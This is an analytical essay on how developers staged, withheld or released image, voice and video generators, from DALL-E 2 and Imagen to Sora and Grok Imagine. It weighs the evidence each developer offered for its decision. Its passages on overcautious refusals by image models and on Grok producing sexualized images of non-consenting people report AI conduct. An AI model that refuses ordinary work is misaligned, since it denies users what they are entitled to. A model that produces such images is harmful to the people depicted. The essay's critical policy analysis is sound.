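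Published guidance partly covers how to stage access. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list staged release among the ways to reduce risk. They tell developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, update their assessments before each major decision to proceed, and record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. Publishing the threshold before a stage begins would make it harder for a developer to adjust it to fit the result.

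The question that early access is meant to answer has to suit the people who take part. Project Glasswing could show how many flaws skilled defenders would find and how many they would fix, and Anthropic published both counts. But its partners were not criminals, so their work could not show whether safeguards would stop criminals. Anthropic sensibly planned to study that separately by trying new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. The Fairwind members used Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, so their work couldn't show how well the guardrails resisted attack. Google would have needed other tests for that, such as paying specialists to try to get around them.

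An invitation system like the one OpenAI used for Sora limits the number of users without checking who they are. The developer may therefore observe some abuse, but defenders get no particular advantage.

The stage also has to be large enough for its measure to be informative. Suppose a company offers a voice cloner through clinics and wants to know how often people clone a voice without the speaker's consent. It audits 300 clones by contacting the speakers and finds no such case. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the audit would still have about a 5% chance of finding nothing, so the company can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. A wider release that produced a million clones a year could therefore still include up to 10,000 unauthorized copies.

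With 3,000 audited clones and no unauthorized copies, the company could be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The result would still apply only to clinics. Strangers on a public website would include more people with a reason to cheat, so the company should next widen access to a fairly similar group, such as speech therapists in private practice, and audit again.

A stopping rule for this example might allow the next expansion if the company finds no more than one unauthorized copy in 3,000, and suspend the service if it finds ten or more. With two to nine, the company would keep access unchanged and improve its checks. The rule should also set a date for the company's decision. Without one, a temporary limit can become a permanent refusal that nobody has justified, or the company can lift the limit whenever a competitor launches something similar.

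The security programs have been vaguer about when to widen access. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that a general release of models like Mythos would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Before the end of the month it was selling Fable 5 to the public. The new safeguards may well have been ready by then. But Anthropic had not said in advance what failure rate it would accept, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met the original standard or the company had relaxed it.

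OpenAI is giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber first and has promised access to the rest of the Red tier later. It could still improve this plan by announcing how many serious flaws those customers should have fixed before the expansion, and what kind of misuse would postpone it.

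## How image and voice generators were released or held back

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to larger groups three times in 2022. Each time, it said it had learned enough to expand access, but it never said beforehand what it would need to learn. Other developers of image and voice generators named benefits and harms but rarely said what evidence would have changed their decisions. Some of their reasons are documented, while others can only be inferred from the timing or from what competitors were doing.

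### DALL-E 2's waitlist

DALL-E 2 turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI said in *DALL·E 2* that it hoped the model would "empower people to express themselves creatively". The harms it named were deceptive images of real people, violent or sexual images, and biased pictures of particular groups.

In February 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in its image generator, DALL-E 2. One of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users in at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed and gave about 400 people, including its own employees and board members, access for non-commercial use. It then widened access in steps.

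| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Evidence of safety in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Fewer than 5 in 10,000 downloaded or shared images flagged |
| July 20 | 1 million people invited from the waitlist, with paid credits | More accurate filters, without error rates |
| September 28 | Anyone who signed up | Stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse, without error rates |

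The May figures come from *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, so the confirmed rate was below 15 in 100,000. This was real evidence, but it covered a small group of users whom OpenAI had largely chosen and had asked not to share realistic faces. The count also left out any violations the detection system missed. By September, users were making more than 2 million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared all of them and the May rate had held, reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day.

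The evidence of benefit consisted of examples. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) mentioned music videos for young cancer patients, magazine covers and planned illustrations for children's books. Extra images cost about three cents each, much less than hiring an illustrator. OpenAI did not compare DALL·E with stock pictures or older software.

The preview led OpenAI to change how the model handled prompts such as "firefighter" that didn't specify race or gender. OpenAI reported that users in an internal evaluation were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Researchers had earlier tried to reduce harm by filtering sexual images out of the training data, but this made the model produce fewer images of women in general.

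Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to launch because they saw "that others were catching up". The company's announcements that year didn't mention competition as a motive.

### Why Google kept Imagen

In May 2022, about a month after DALL-E 2's preview began, Google researchers Saharia, Chan and colleagues described Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. In their tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. The researchers wrote that such models could extend human creativity and lead to new tools for artists, but Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration.

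The researchers held Imagen back partly because people could use it for harassment and misinformation. They also cited its training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. A small internal assessment suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show them in jobs that fit Western gender stereotypes.

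Imagen was also worse at drawing people. Raters shown a real photograph next to an Imagen picture chose Imagen's as the more realistic 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the test left out pictures of people. A score of 50% would mean that Imagen's pictures looked as real as the photographs. Poorer faces were a reason to doubt the product's quality, but they would also make convincing fakes harder to produce.

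Google gave a more specific reason than most, because it identified a fault in the data that could be fixed and checked. But Saharia and colleagues did not measure the misuse they feared or say how much better the data had to be. In August 2022 Google was still withholding Imagen and considering a framework for a later release, according to the Taipei Times (2022). The newspaper wrote that intellectual property concerns drove the secrecy of most large technology companies as much as public safety did, but nothing in the Imagen paper confirms this about Google.

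Google eventually released Imagen, offering it to cloud customers in 2023 and putting a later version in its public chatbot in February 2024.

### Stable Diffusion's open release

Stability AI, a much smaller company, took the opposite approach in August 2022. It gave Stable Diffusion to researchers first and published the weights for everyone later that month, after they had leaked. Its chief executive said in the *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model would "enable billions to be more creative, happy and communicative".

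The evidence was that more than 10,000 people testing Stability AI's model were making 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. These figures showed that the model was popular with its testers, but not that it made anyone happier, and they didn't measure misuse. Stability AI wrote that the tests had provided "numerous insights" but didn't say what they were.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said the company had worked hard on a "safe and ethical release", but it named no specific harm. The two safeguards were a license that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and a classifier that removed unwanted images. Users could readily adjust the classifier's settings, and they could also switch it off because they had the whole program on their own computers.

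Stability AI trained the model mainly on images from LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same organization whose earlier dataset had faults that Google treated as a reason to delay release. Stability AI selected pictures that testers' ratings suggested were beautiful, which would not necessarily remove stereotypes.

People soon used the model to cause the harm that OpenAI had tried hardest to prevent. Later in 2022, MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote that people were already making realistic pornography with it. Reddit had banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rules on intimate images made without consent. With an additional tool, a user could adapt the model to depict a particular person, using three to five pictures.

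Open release brought benefits that a waitlist could not. Artists could run the model at home on a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory, researchers could inspect it, and developers could build on it without OpenAI's permission. Stability AI also benefited, raising $101 million, as VentureBeat reported.

### What happened to the others' restraint

DALL-E 2's safeguards seem to have worked well. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had made it produce particularly offensive content. But Stable Diffusion, an open model, became available less than five months after DALL-E 2 appeared, and anyone OpenAI refused could then use it instead.

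Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible because it had proved such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked. Stability AI acknowledged building on insights from both DALL-E 2 and Imagen, so Google's refusal to share code did not stop its ideas from spreading either. Still, Stable Diffusion came mainly from earlier work by researchers in Munich and at Runway. A similar open model might have appeared without DALL-E 2, though perhaps later.

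The three researchers also complain that OpenAI's report on the model's risks barely mentioned copycats. This is slightly unfair, since Vox quotes a passage in which OpenAI warned that even a limited preview could "motivate various actors to increase their investment", although it launched the model anyway.

It is harder to tell whether Stable Diffusion's open release led OpenAI to drop its DALL·E waitlist 37 days later. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits better safety systems and doesn't mention competitors. Slashdot's *OpenAI Will Remove Its Waitlist for DALL-E, Giving Anyone Immediate Access* (2022) notes that Midjourney was also public by then. The timing suggests that competition played a part. However, OpenAI had begun inviting a million people in July, before Stable Diffusion was public, so Stable Diffusion can at most have sped up a process already under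 way.

Google withheld its image generator for longer, which shows that an open competitor doesn't force every company to respond. This still kept Google's own product from making harmful pictures, but it now protected fewer people from appearing in them, because users could switch to Stable Diffusion.

### Voicebox and VALL-E 2

In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second sample. Meta suggested that such technology could let blind people hear written messages in their friends' voices and let travelers speak a foreign language in their own voices. It published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and code, citing potential misuse. Meta's researchers had built a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. Later that year Meta let the public try a successor, Audiobox, in an online demonstration.

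Microsoft described its voice generator VALL-E 2 in June 2024. Its researchers reported that the model matched human speech on two standard tests, and suggested that it could generate speech for people with aphasia or ALS. They also warned that it could be used to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate a particular speaker. Microsoft called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said it had no plans to put the model in a product or open it to the public.

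Both companies named plausible benefits and harms without estimating either. Most of their evidence was about speech quality, and better speech increases both the benefit and the danger.

Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, but other parts of the company made similar tools available. Its Azure cloud service has a "personal voice" feature for which customers supply a recording of the speaker's consent, according to Microsoft's documentation. In August 2025, the company also published the weights of VibeVoice, the speech generator whose code it had to remove days later.

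### Voice Engine, with and without cloning

OpenAI let customers generate speech with its Voice Engine model but didn't let them use it to clone voices. It developed the model in late 2022 and found that it could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company used Voice Engine in September 2023 to let ChatGPT speak, with voices based on professional actors. In November it sold developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample.

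Custom voices went only to a few partners. In OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on March 29, the company described five uses:

- Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs and spoken responses for children.
- HeyGen, a video company, translated speakers into other languages in their own voices.
- Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili.
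- Livox offered less robotic voices to people who can't speak.
- Doctors at the health system Lifespan recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using a video from a school project.

These examples are better than a general claim of benefit because they name actual users, but OpenAI gave no numbers and no comparison with preset voices. Several of the uses might not need voice cloning. For example, a health worker could learn just as much from feedback in a preset voice, provided its Swahili was good.

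OpenAI said that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, which were "especially top of mind in an election year". It required partners to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company believed that any broad release should also verify that the speaker had knowingly taken part and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It urged banks to stop using voices as passwords.

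BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had planned to offer custom voices to 100 developers on March 7, 2024. OpenAI had already set prices and planned to favor apps with a social benefit or responsible uses. It postponed the launch and announced the preview later that month without opening sign-ups. BGR suspects that OpenAI wanted to avoid controversy before the election. OpenAI cited the election as a risk, but did not attribute the postponement to it in anything it published.

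OpenAI has since released custom voices, but only to customers it approves. More than a year after the preview, only partners had them. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access", still limited to eligible customers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, told interested developers to contact OpenAI's sales team about eligibility.

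OpenAI has met part of its 2024 standard by requiring the voice in the sample to match the one in the consent recording. Since July 31, 2026, supported audio from its newer voice model has carried a hidden watermark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The developer guide doesn't mention a list of blocked voices, though OpenAI may have one. The company hasn't published its eligibility rules or how many applicants it refuses.

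OpenAI now advertises the benefit to brands rather than to patients and health workers, and its rules also suit brands better. OpenAI limits each organization to 20 voices created from recordings, which is enough for a company with one recognizable voice, but a busy hospital could reach the limit in weeks. The consent phrase could also exclude someone like the Lifespan patient, the most sympathetic example from 2024.

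### Election fears

A recent case supported the fear that OpenAI cited in 2024. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary that January, thousands of voters received automated calls in an artificial voice that imitated President Joe Biden. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) described the calls and noted that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to the public. People could therefore cause this harm without Voice Engine, and OpenAI's announcement did not estimate how much risk releasing it would add.

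Total spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterms measures how much campaigns use the technology, not how many voters it deceives, so it can't show whether the fear of impersonation was right. Campaign advertisements also usually name their sponsor, whereas the New Hampshire calls depended on hiding who had made them. If a monitoring group found 500 AI-made advertisements, of which 450 used artificial scenery and 50 showed an opponent giving an invented speech, only the 50 would be relevant to the fear of impersonation, and only those with a cloned voice would be relevant to Voice Engine.

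A proper test would count fake recordings of real people, estimate how many voters heard and believed them, and trace which tools produced them. Tracing the tools matters most for a release decision, because without it even a large number of deceptive advertisements would not show that withholding Voice Engine had been pointless, or that releasing it would have made things worse.

OpenAI widened access to custom voices shortly before the midterm election year began and was still accepting requests two months before the vote. Either it was satisfied with its consent checks or it was less worried about elections than before, but it has not said which.

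### Everyday delight and hypothetical harm

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator's ability to produce photorealistic pictures, include reliable text in images and transform pictures that users upload. In 2022, OpenAI had tried to block all likenesses of public figures, but it now allowed them unless the person opted out.

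Joanne Jang, who had signed the DALL-E 2 update in 2022 and now led OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that staff often caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when they could hurt someone. She came to think the question was flawed because it required people to justify "subtle, everyday benefits" against hypothetical worst cases. Refusing also causes losses that nobody sees, such as the ideas and friendly exchanges that never happen.

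This argument has a lot of merit. A small pleasure can add up to a large benefit when millions of people share it, but its loss is easy to overlook because people don't campaign over blocked jokes. Strict rules can also do harm. Earlier versions refused requests to make a person look heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, and Jang pointed out that these refusals implied the features were offensive. A ban on swastikas would block history lessons along with propaganda. In such cases, the company can reduce real harm by loosening its rules, with little added danger if its filters can distinguish acceptable uses from harmful ones.

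Jang's argument is weaker for pictures of real people. By March 2025, Stable Diffusion's users had been making sexual images of real people for more than two years, so the harm was no longer hypothetical. The people who enjoy a picture are also usually not the people it humiliates. An opt-out list helps only those who know about it and act in time. Jang doesn't explain in her post what would protect a private person whose photograph a stranger uploads.

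Inaction also does less harm than she suggests. People could have pursued many of the ideas that OpenAI blocked with other image generators, and a cautious company could have loosened its rules later. The availability of other generators also reduces the marginal risk, because a determined abuser could use them too.

Jang makes an exception to her principle for users under 18, for whom the company "decided to play it safe" with stronger protections. That is sensible, but it implies that some possible harms are bad enough to outweigh everyday enjoyment. The disagreement is then about which harms are that bad and how likely they are, and she estimates neither the benefit nor the harm in her post. In 2022 she had at least reported how many images reviewers confirmed as violations.

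Even rough figures would have helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the looser rules gave 100 million users an average of 20 cents' worth of enjoyment, or $20 million in total. If they also led to humiliating fakes of 20 more people, that would be $1 million of enjoyment per victim, but with 2,000 more victims it would be $10,000. Many people would reject the second trade, and some would reject both. Without an estimate of the number of victims, nobody can tell which one OpenAI's decision was closer to.

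Casper and colleagues made the opposite mistake in 2022. They were not convinced that image generators had any fundamental social benefit besides entertainment, and they thought entertainment was too small a benefit to justify the harm of sexual fakes. They asked developers for a full comparison of harms and benefits but did not estimate the value of the entertainment themselves. Their conclusion may be right for an open model that anyone can adapt to make sexual fakes of a classmate, but it is harder to defend for a service that blocks such images and lets people illustrate birthday cards.

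Jang attributed the change to experience and better technical controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests two other reasons: xAI's looser rules for Grok and political pressure on AI companies to moderate less. Both are plausible, but they are the outlet's inferences. OpenAI kept some controls in the later ChatGPT Images 2.0. It says the system checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

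### How much rivals' releases mattered

| Case | Reason the developer gave | What rivals offered | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Learn from a few users, then widen access as safety improved | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were public by September | Open to everyone within six months |
| Imagen, 2022 | Misuse, bias and faulty training data | DALL-E 2 was in preview | Cloud customers in 2023, the public in 2024 |
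| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Make image generation available to billions | DALL-E 2 had a waitlist | Open weights; quick misuse |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Potential misuse | Start-ups were selling voice cloning | Public demonstration of a successor |
| VALL-E 2, 2024 | Research only; impersonation | Voice cloning was widely on sale | Open weights for a different speech model in 2025 |
| Voice Engine custom voices, 2024 | Misuse, especially in an election year | Voice cloning was widely on sale | Approved customers, more widely from December 2025 |
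| ChatGPT images, 2025 | More creative freedom, with more precise controls | Grok had few restrictions | A later version with several layers of filters |

Companies' decisions depended on more than what their rivals had released. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs was worth $1.1 billion by January 2024, about a year after it launched, Entrepreneur reported. OpenAI still limited custom voices to a few partners for most of the next two years. Waiting may have hurt OpenAI relatively little, because it could sell preset voices made with the same model. Stability AI had no comparable product to sell instead, and its openness distinguished it from larger companies. Neither company gave these explanations, though they fit the facts.

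Over time, most of the developers moved toward wider access. Rivals' products may have pushed them to do so, but the developers' filters and consent checks were also improving, and seven cases are too few to separate the two causes. The only direct evidence of competitive pressure is Brundage's remark about OpenAI's researchers. It concerns the first preview of DALL-E 2, which preceded all the rival releases in the table.

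None of the announcements argued that a rival's tool had already made the harm unavoidable. A developer that believes this should say so, because outsiders could then check how many people use the rival's tool, whether it is as easy to use, and whether it blocks the same requests. For DALL-E 2 in September 2022, that comparison would probably have supported removing the waitlist but keeping the ban on real people's faces. Stable Diffusion already let anyone with a suitable computer make fakes of real people, but lifting the ban would have let 1.5 million DALL-E 2 users make them with only a web browser.

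## Sora and Grok Imagine from launch to outcome

The developers of most image and voice generators never published enough for outsiders to compare their claims with the results. Two later releases are better documented. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, less than seven months after launching an app for it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok in January 2026, after users had made huge numbers of sexualized pictures.

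### Three announcements for Sora

OpenAI announced Sora three times, and the claimed benefits changed each time. The table draws on the company's *Sora* (February 2024), *Sora is here* (2024) and *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

| Date | Who got access | Main benefits claimed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers | A step toward AGI; help for creative professionals |
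| December 2024 | Adults who paid for ChatGPT, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | New kinds of creativity and storytelling; time for society to develop norms |
| September 2025 | People with invitations in the United States and Canada | "Joy, creativity and connection"; progress toward simulating the physical world |

The claim about AGI was an early form of Altman's argument about world models, and it too supported doing the research but not releasing a public app. OpenAI later showed that it could do the research without the app. After it closed the app, the Sora team moved to world models for robotics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.

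The claim about creativity had more evidence. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) records that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, or around 1,700 each. Some professionals evidently found the tool worth returning to. OpenAI didn't report how many films they finished with it, or whether they could have made them as easily with other software.

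The claim about friendship had the weakest support. OpenAI gave the app to its whole staff a week before the launch, and employees said they were making new friends at the company. But they already shared an employer, had reason to be enthusiastic about its product, and had only a week to judge the friendships.

### Altman's six-month test

In his own launch post, *Sora 2*, Altman made a much better claim. He wrote that most users, looking back on the past six months, "should feel that their life is better for using Sora" than it would otherwise have been. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem it would "discontinue offering the service". Unusually for a developer, Altman specified who should benefit, by when and compared with what, and what would happen if they didn't.

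It doesn't specify which users to ask. Suppose a million people try the app and half of them leave. If 70% of those who stay and 10% of those who leave think it improved their lives, the app passes among current users but fails among everyone who tried it, at 40%. A company that surveyed only active accounts would get the higher figure.

People may also misjudge how their lives would have gone without an app. Altman's experience with TikTok, a rival to Sora, shows that people can enjoy an app much more than they benefit from it. In The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), he recalls making himself use TikTok while OpenAI was building Sora. He began with ten minutes before bed and ended up spending three hours on it one Saturday. He enjoyed it "in the moment like a drug" and then deleted it, although his usage data until that day would have suggested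 that he was a very satisfied customer.

OpenAI could have run a stronger test with little extra effort, because it was already rationing invitations. It could have invited people at random from those waiting, then asked both the invited and the uninvited the same questions about their lives three months later. The comparison would have been imperfect, because people without the app could still watch its videos elsewhere, and an app designed for groups of friends works less well if a lottery splits them up. But OpenAI would have had answers from people who had gone without Sora, instead of relying on users to guess what their lives would be like without it.

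The app also had a built-in system for periodically polling users about their wellbeing, which gave OpenAI a way to apply Altman's test. OpenAI does not appear to have published any poll results or an answer to the test. It announced the closure on March 24, 2026, six days before even the first users could have looked back on six months. The app kept running until April 26, so OpenAI still had time to poll them after the six-month mark.

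### Invitations, consent and watermarks

In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented the initial invitation system as a way for people to arrive with their friends. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) also listed invitations among the safety measures, as part of iterative deployment. Despite the limit on numbers, the app reached a million downloads sooner than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

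The most careful safeguard covered users' own faces and voices. To appear in videos, a user made a short recording, which the app used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. The user then chose who else could use that likeness and could withdraw permission later. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI meant to block videos of all other real people, and in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) it specifically promised measures to block public figures who had not opted in.

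In December 2024 OpenAI put a visible watermark on Sora's videos by default but let paying users download files without it, because artists had complained that it got in the way of their work. Those files still carried hidden data about their origin. For the 2025 app, OpenAI put a visible watermark on every video. This was a sensible change because many more people on a social app would come across a clip without knowing who had made it.

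Before the 2025 launch, OpenAI tested its filters on thousands of prompts that testers had written to get around them. The filters stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness, 96.8% of extremist or hateful videos and 95.1% of violent ones. They let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless requests, depending on the category. If real attempts resembled the test prompts, 10,000 attempts to make a sexual video of somebody would have produced about 160 videos, far fewer than with no filter but still harmful to the people shown in them.

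OpenAI published results for six categories of sexual, violent, hateful, political or self-harm content. It gave no figures for copyrighted characters, or for videos that were insulting without being sexual or violent. Most of the public disputes that followed were about these two kinds of content.

### King, Cranston and Homer Simpson

Within three weeks of the launch, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were circulating widely on social media. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes clips in which King robbed a grocery store, fled from the police and acted out racial stereotypes. OpenAI's block on public figures evidently didn't cover him. The company stopped the videos after King's estate complained, but maintained that there were strong free speech interests in showing historical figures.

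OpenAI's free speech argument had some merit, since banning depictions of all dead public figures would also rule out their use in history lessons and satire. But the consent system relied on a recording, which dead people can't make, so OpenAI allowed depictions of them until a family objected. King's estate had the standing to get a quick response, which most families lack.

TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that users generated the likeness of Bryan Cranston, a living actor who had not opted in. The policy was sound in his case, but enforcement failed. Cranston alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and the main talent agencies on better controls.

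OpenAI launched Sora with loose copyright rules. Users could generate a ten-second clip of Homer Simpson performing Irish dance within minutes. Soon afterward, in *Sora update #1*, Altman promised copyright owners a share of future revenue and more control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. He wrote that many owners were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people used their characters, or to forbid it. NPR (2025) reported that by October 20 OpenAI had said it would block well-known characters on its public feed and take down existing videos that broke the rules.

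OpenAI responded to each of these complaints within weeks, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. But it had already described similar rules in February 2024, when it wrote that a Sora product would reject requests for celebrities' likenesses and for other people's intellectual property. The 2025 app launched 19 months later with looser rules on characters than planned, and OpenAI then tightened them under pressure.

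### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the closure, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). It reported that Sora's worldwide users peaked at about a million soon after the launch and later fell below 500,000, and that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. These figures are approximate because the user counts are estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb and the loss figure comes from one unnamed person. Axios reported that downloads had dropped 45% by January.

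OpenAI was also short of chips. It was about to finish a new model for coding and business products, where it trailed Anthropic, and video was using computing power that those products needed. After working out the cost, the company canceled a training run for its next video model. Disney had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but no money changed hands. The losses also undercut Altman's earlier reply to critics that products such as Sora would help pay for scientific AI.

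Altman gave the same explanation in public. "It's always about compute," he said in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, adding that good projects sometimes end because they aren't the most important ones. He came closest to citing users' welfare when he discussed OpenAI's abandoned plan to build Sora into ChatGPT. The company realized that this would create incentives and lead to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026).

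None of this answers the six-month question, since a product can lose money and still benefit its users, or make money while harming them. OpenAI closed Sora because the chips were worth more to the company elsewhere, and it might have done so even if every user had loved the product.

The drop in users is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a large benefit, since people tend to keep using things that improve their lives. But someone can greatly enjoy making a birthday film for a friend and have no reason to come back. The tighter rules on famous characters, such as Homer Simpson, may also have driven away people who came to make videos of them.

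The figures allow a rough comparison of cost and value. A loss of $1 million a day across 500,000 users is $2 each per day, or about $60 a month. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American users valued all their AI tools together at an average of $124.50 a month. To justify Sora's losses, its average user would have had to get nearly half that value from a single video app, on top of anything they paid. A few enthusiasts may have valued it that much, but it seems unlikely that the average user did. Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day* describes the user figures as daily, however. If so, more people used the app over a month, and the loss per person was smaller.

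Closing the app did not undo its harms either. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* quotes Sam Gregory, head of the human rights group Witness. He argued that Sora had made it normal to be unsure whether online content is real, from casual comedy to footage of war, and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone". This effect would be very hard to measure, and other companies' generators contributed to it. But the videos that people had already downloaded and posted remained in circulation. Software developers could also keep using the model for another five months, until September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

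### Grok's "spicy" mode and the edit button

xAI launched Grok Imagine for paying subscribers in August 2025. The tool made pictures and turned them into short videos, and users could choose among several styles, including a "spicy" one that allowed partial nudity. A reporter for the technology site The Verge tried it almost at once. She asked for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift at a music festival, picked one, selected the spicy style and got a video of Swift topless, although she had never asked for nudity. xAI's own rules for users prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

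A different feature caused the larger problem. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI then owned, added a button that let people use Grok to edit pictures on the site, including other people's, without needing the poster's consent. Users also replied to women's photographs telling Grok to put the women in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation, where the women and their followers could see them.

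X restricted the feature twice in January. On January 9 it limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, though free users could still edit pictures in the separate Grok app. A fee reduces the number of images and gives the company a payment record for anyone who breaks the law, but it does not address whether the woman in the photograph consented. On January 14 X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the site from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said it would block such images from being generated where they were illegal.

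The second restriction addressed the right problem but didn't fully work. Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualize them, telling it that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests and 29 of 43 in a later round. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused all of the same or very similar requests.

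### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images on X in the 11 days before the first restriction took full effect, or about 190 a minute. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted there, used an AI tool to help classify them, and judged 65% to be sexualized. The New York Times published a lower count at about the same time.

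| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days | 9 days |
| Images Grok posted on X | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Who the images had to show | Men, women or children | Women |
| Share judged sexualized | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated number | About 3 million | About 1.8 million |

The CCDH figure comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point, or around 30,000 images. CCDH's definition affects the figure much more. It covered realistic images of people in sexual poses or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so a swimsuit advertisement could have been counted. The Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious estimate, which probably explains most of the gap between the two figures.

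CCDH also didn't examine the users' requests or the original photographs. Its total therefore includes images of invented people, pictures that were already revealing before Grok changed them, and pictures that people requested of themselves. Nobody can tell from the total how many of the 3 million images showed a real person who hadn't agreed. As an illustration, if one in ten did, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

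Both counts probably understate Grok's total output, because they covered only what Grok posted publicly on X and left out pictures that people made privately in the Grok app.

CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This estimate rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 20%, which puts the low end above 18,000. It is also difficult to judge the age of a person in a generated picture. But a reviewer would reasonably treat a harm of this kind as a limit rather than weigh it against customers' enjoyment, so the exact number doesn't change the verdict.

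The counts include some images that users would otherwise have made with existing "nudify" apps. But those apps didn't put a free button beside a woman's photograph and publish the result under her own post. The Times found that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days it studied, up from about 300,000 in the previous nine. The new edit button can't account for the whole increase, because Musk also drew attention to the trend by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. Still, the increase is hard to explain as people merely switching from tools they already used.

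### xAI's case for permissiveness

Musk himself made most of the case for looser rules in posts on X. He argued that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, that it is supposed to refuse illegal requests, and that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He said that Grok should allow partial nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films, when adult settings are on. When British politicians threatened action against X, he accused them of looking for an excuse for censorship.

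Parts of this case are reasonable. Adults can legally buy erotic novels, films and drawings in most democracies, and a generated picture of an invented adult humiliates no specific person. Other companies' filters do block harmless requests, as Jang acknowledged of OpenAI's. If every chatbot refuses, people can't use one to illustrate a romance novel or make a beach scene for a travel brochure. Governments can also abuse the power to decide which pictures people may make, so a company that resists them may be acting in good faith.

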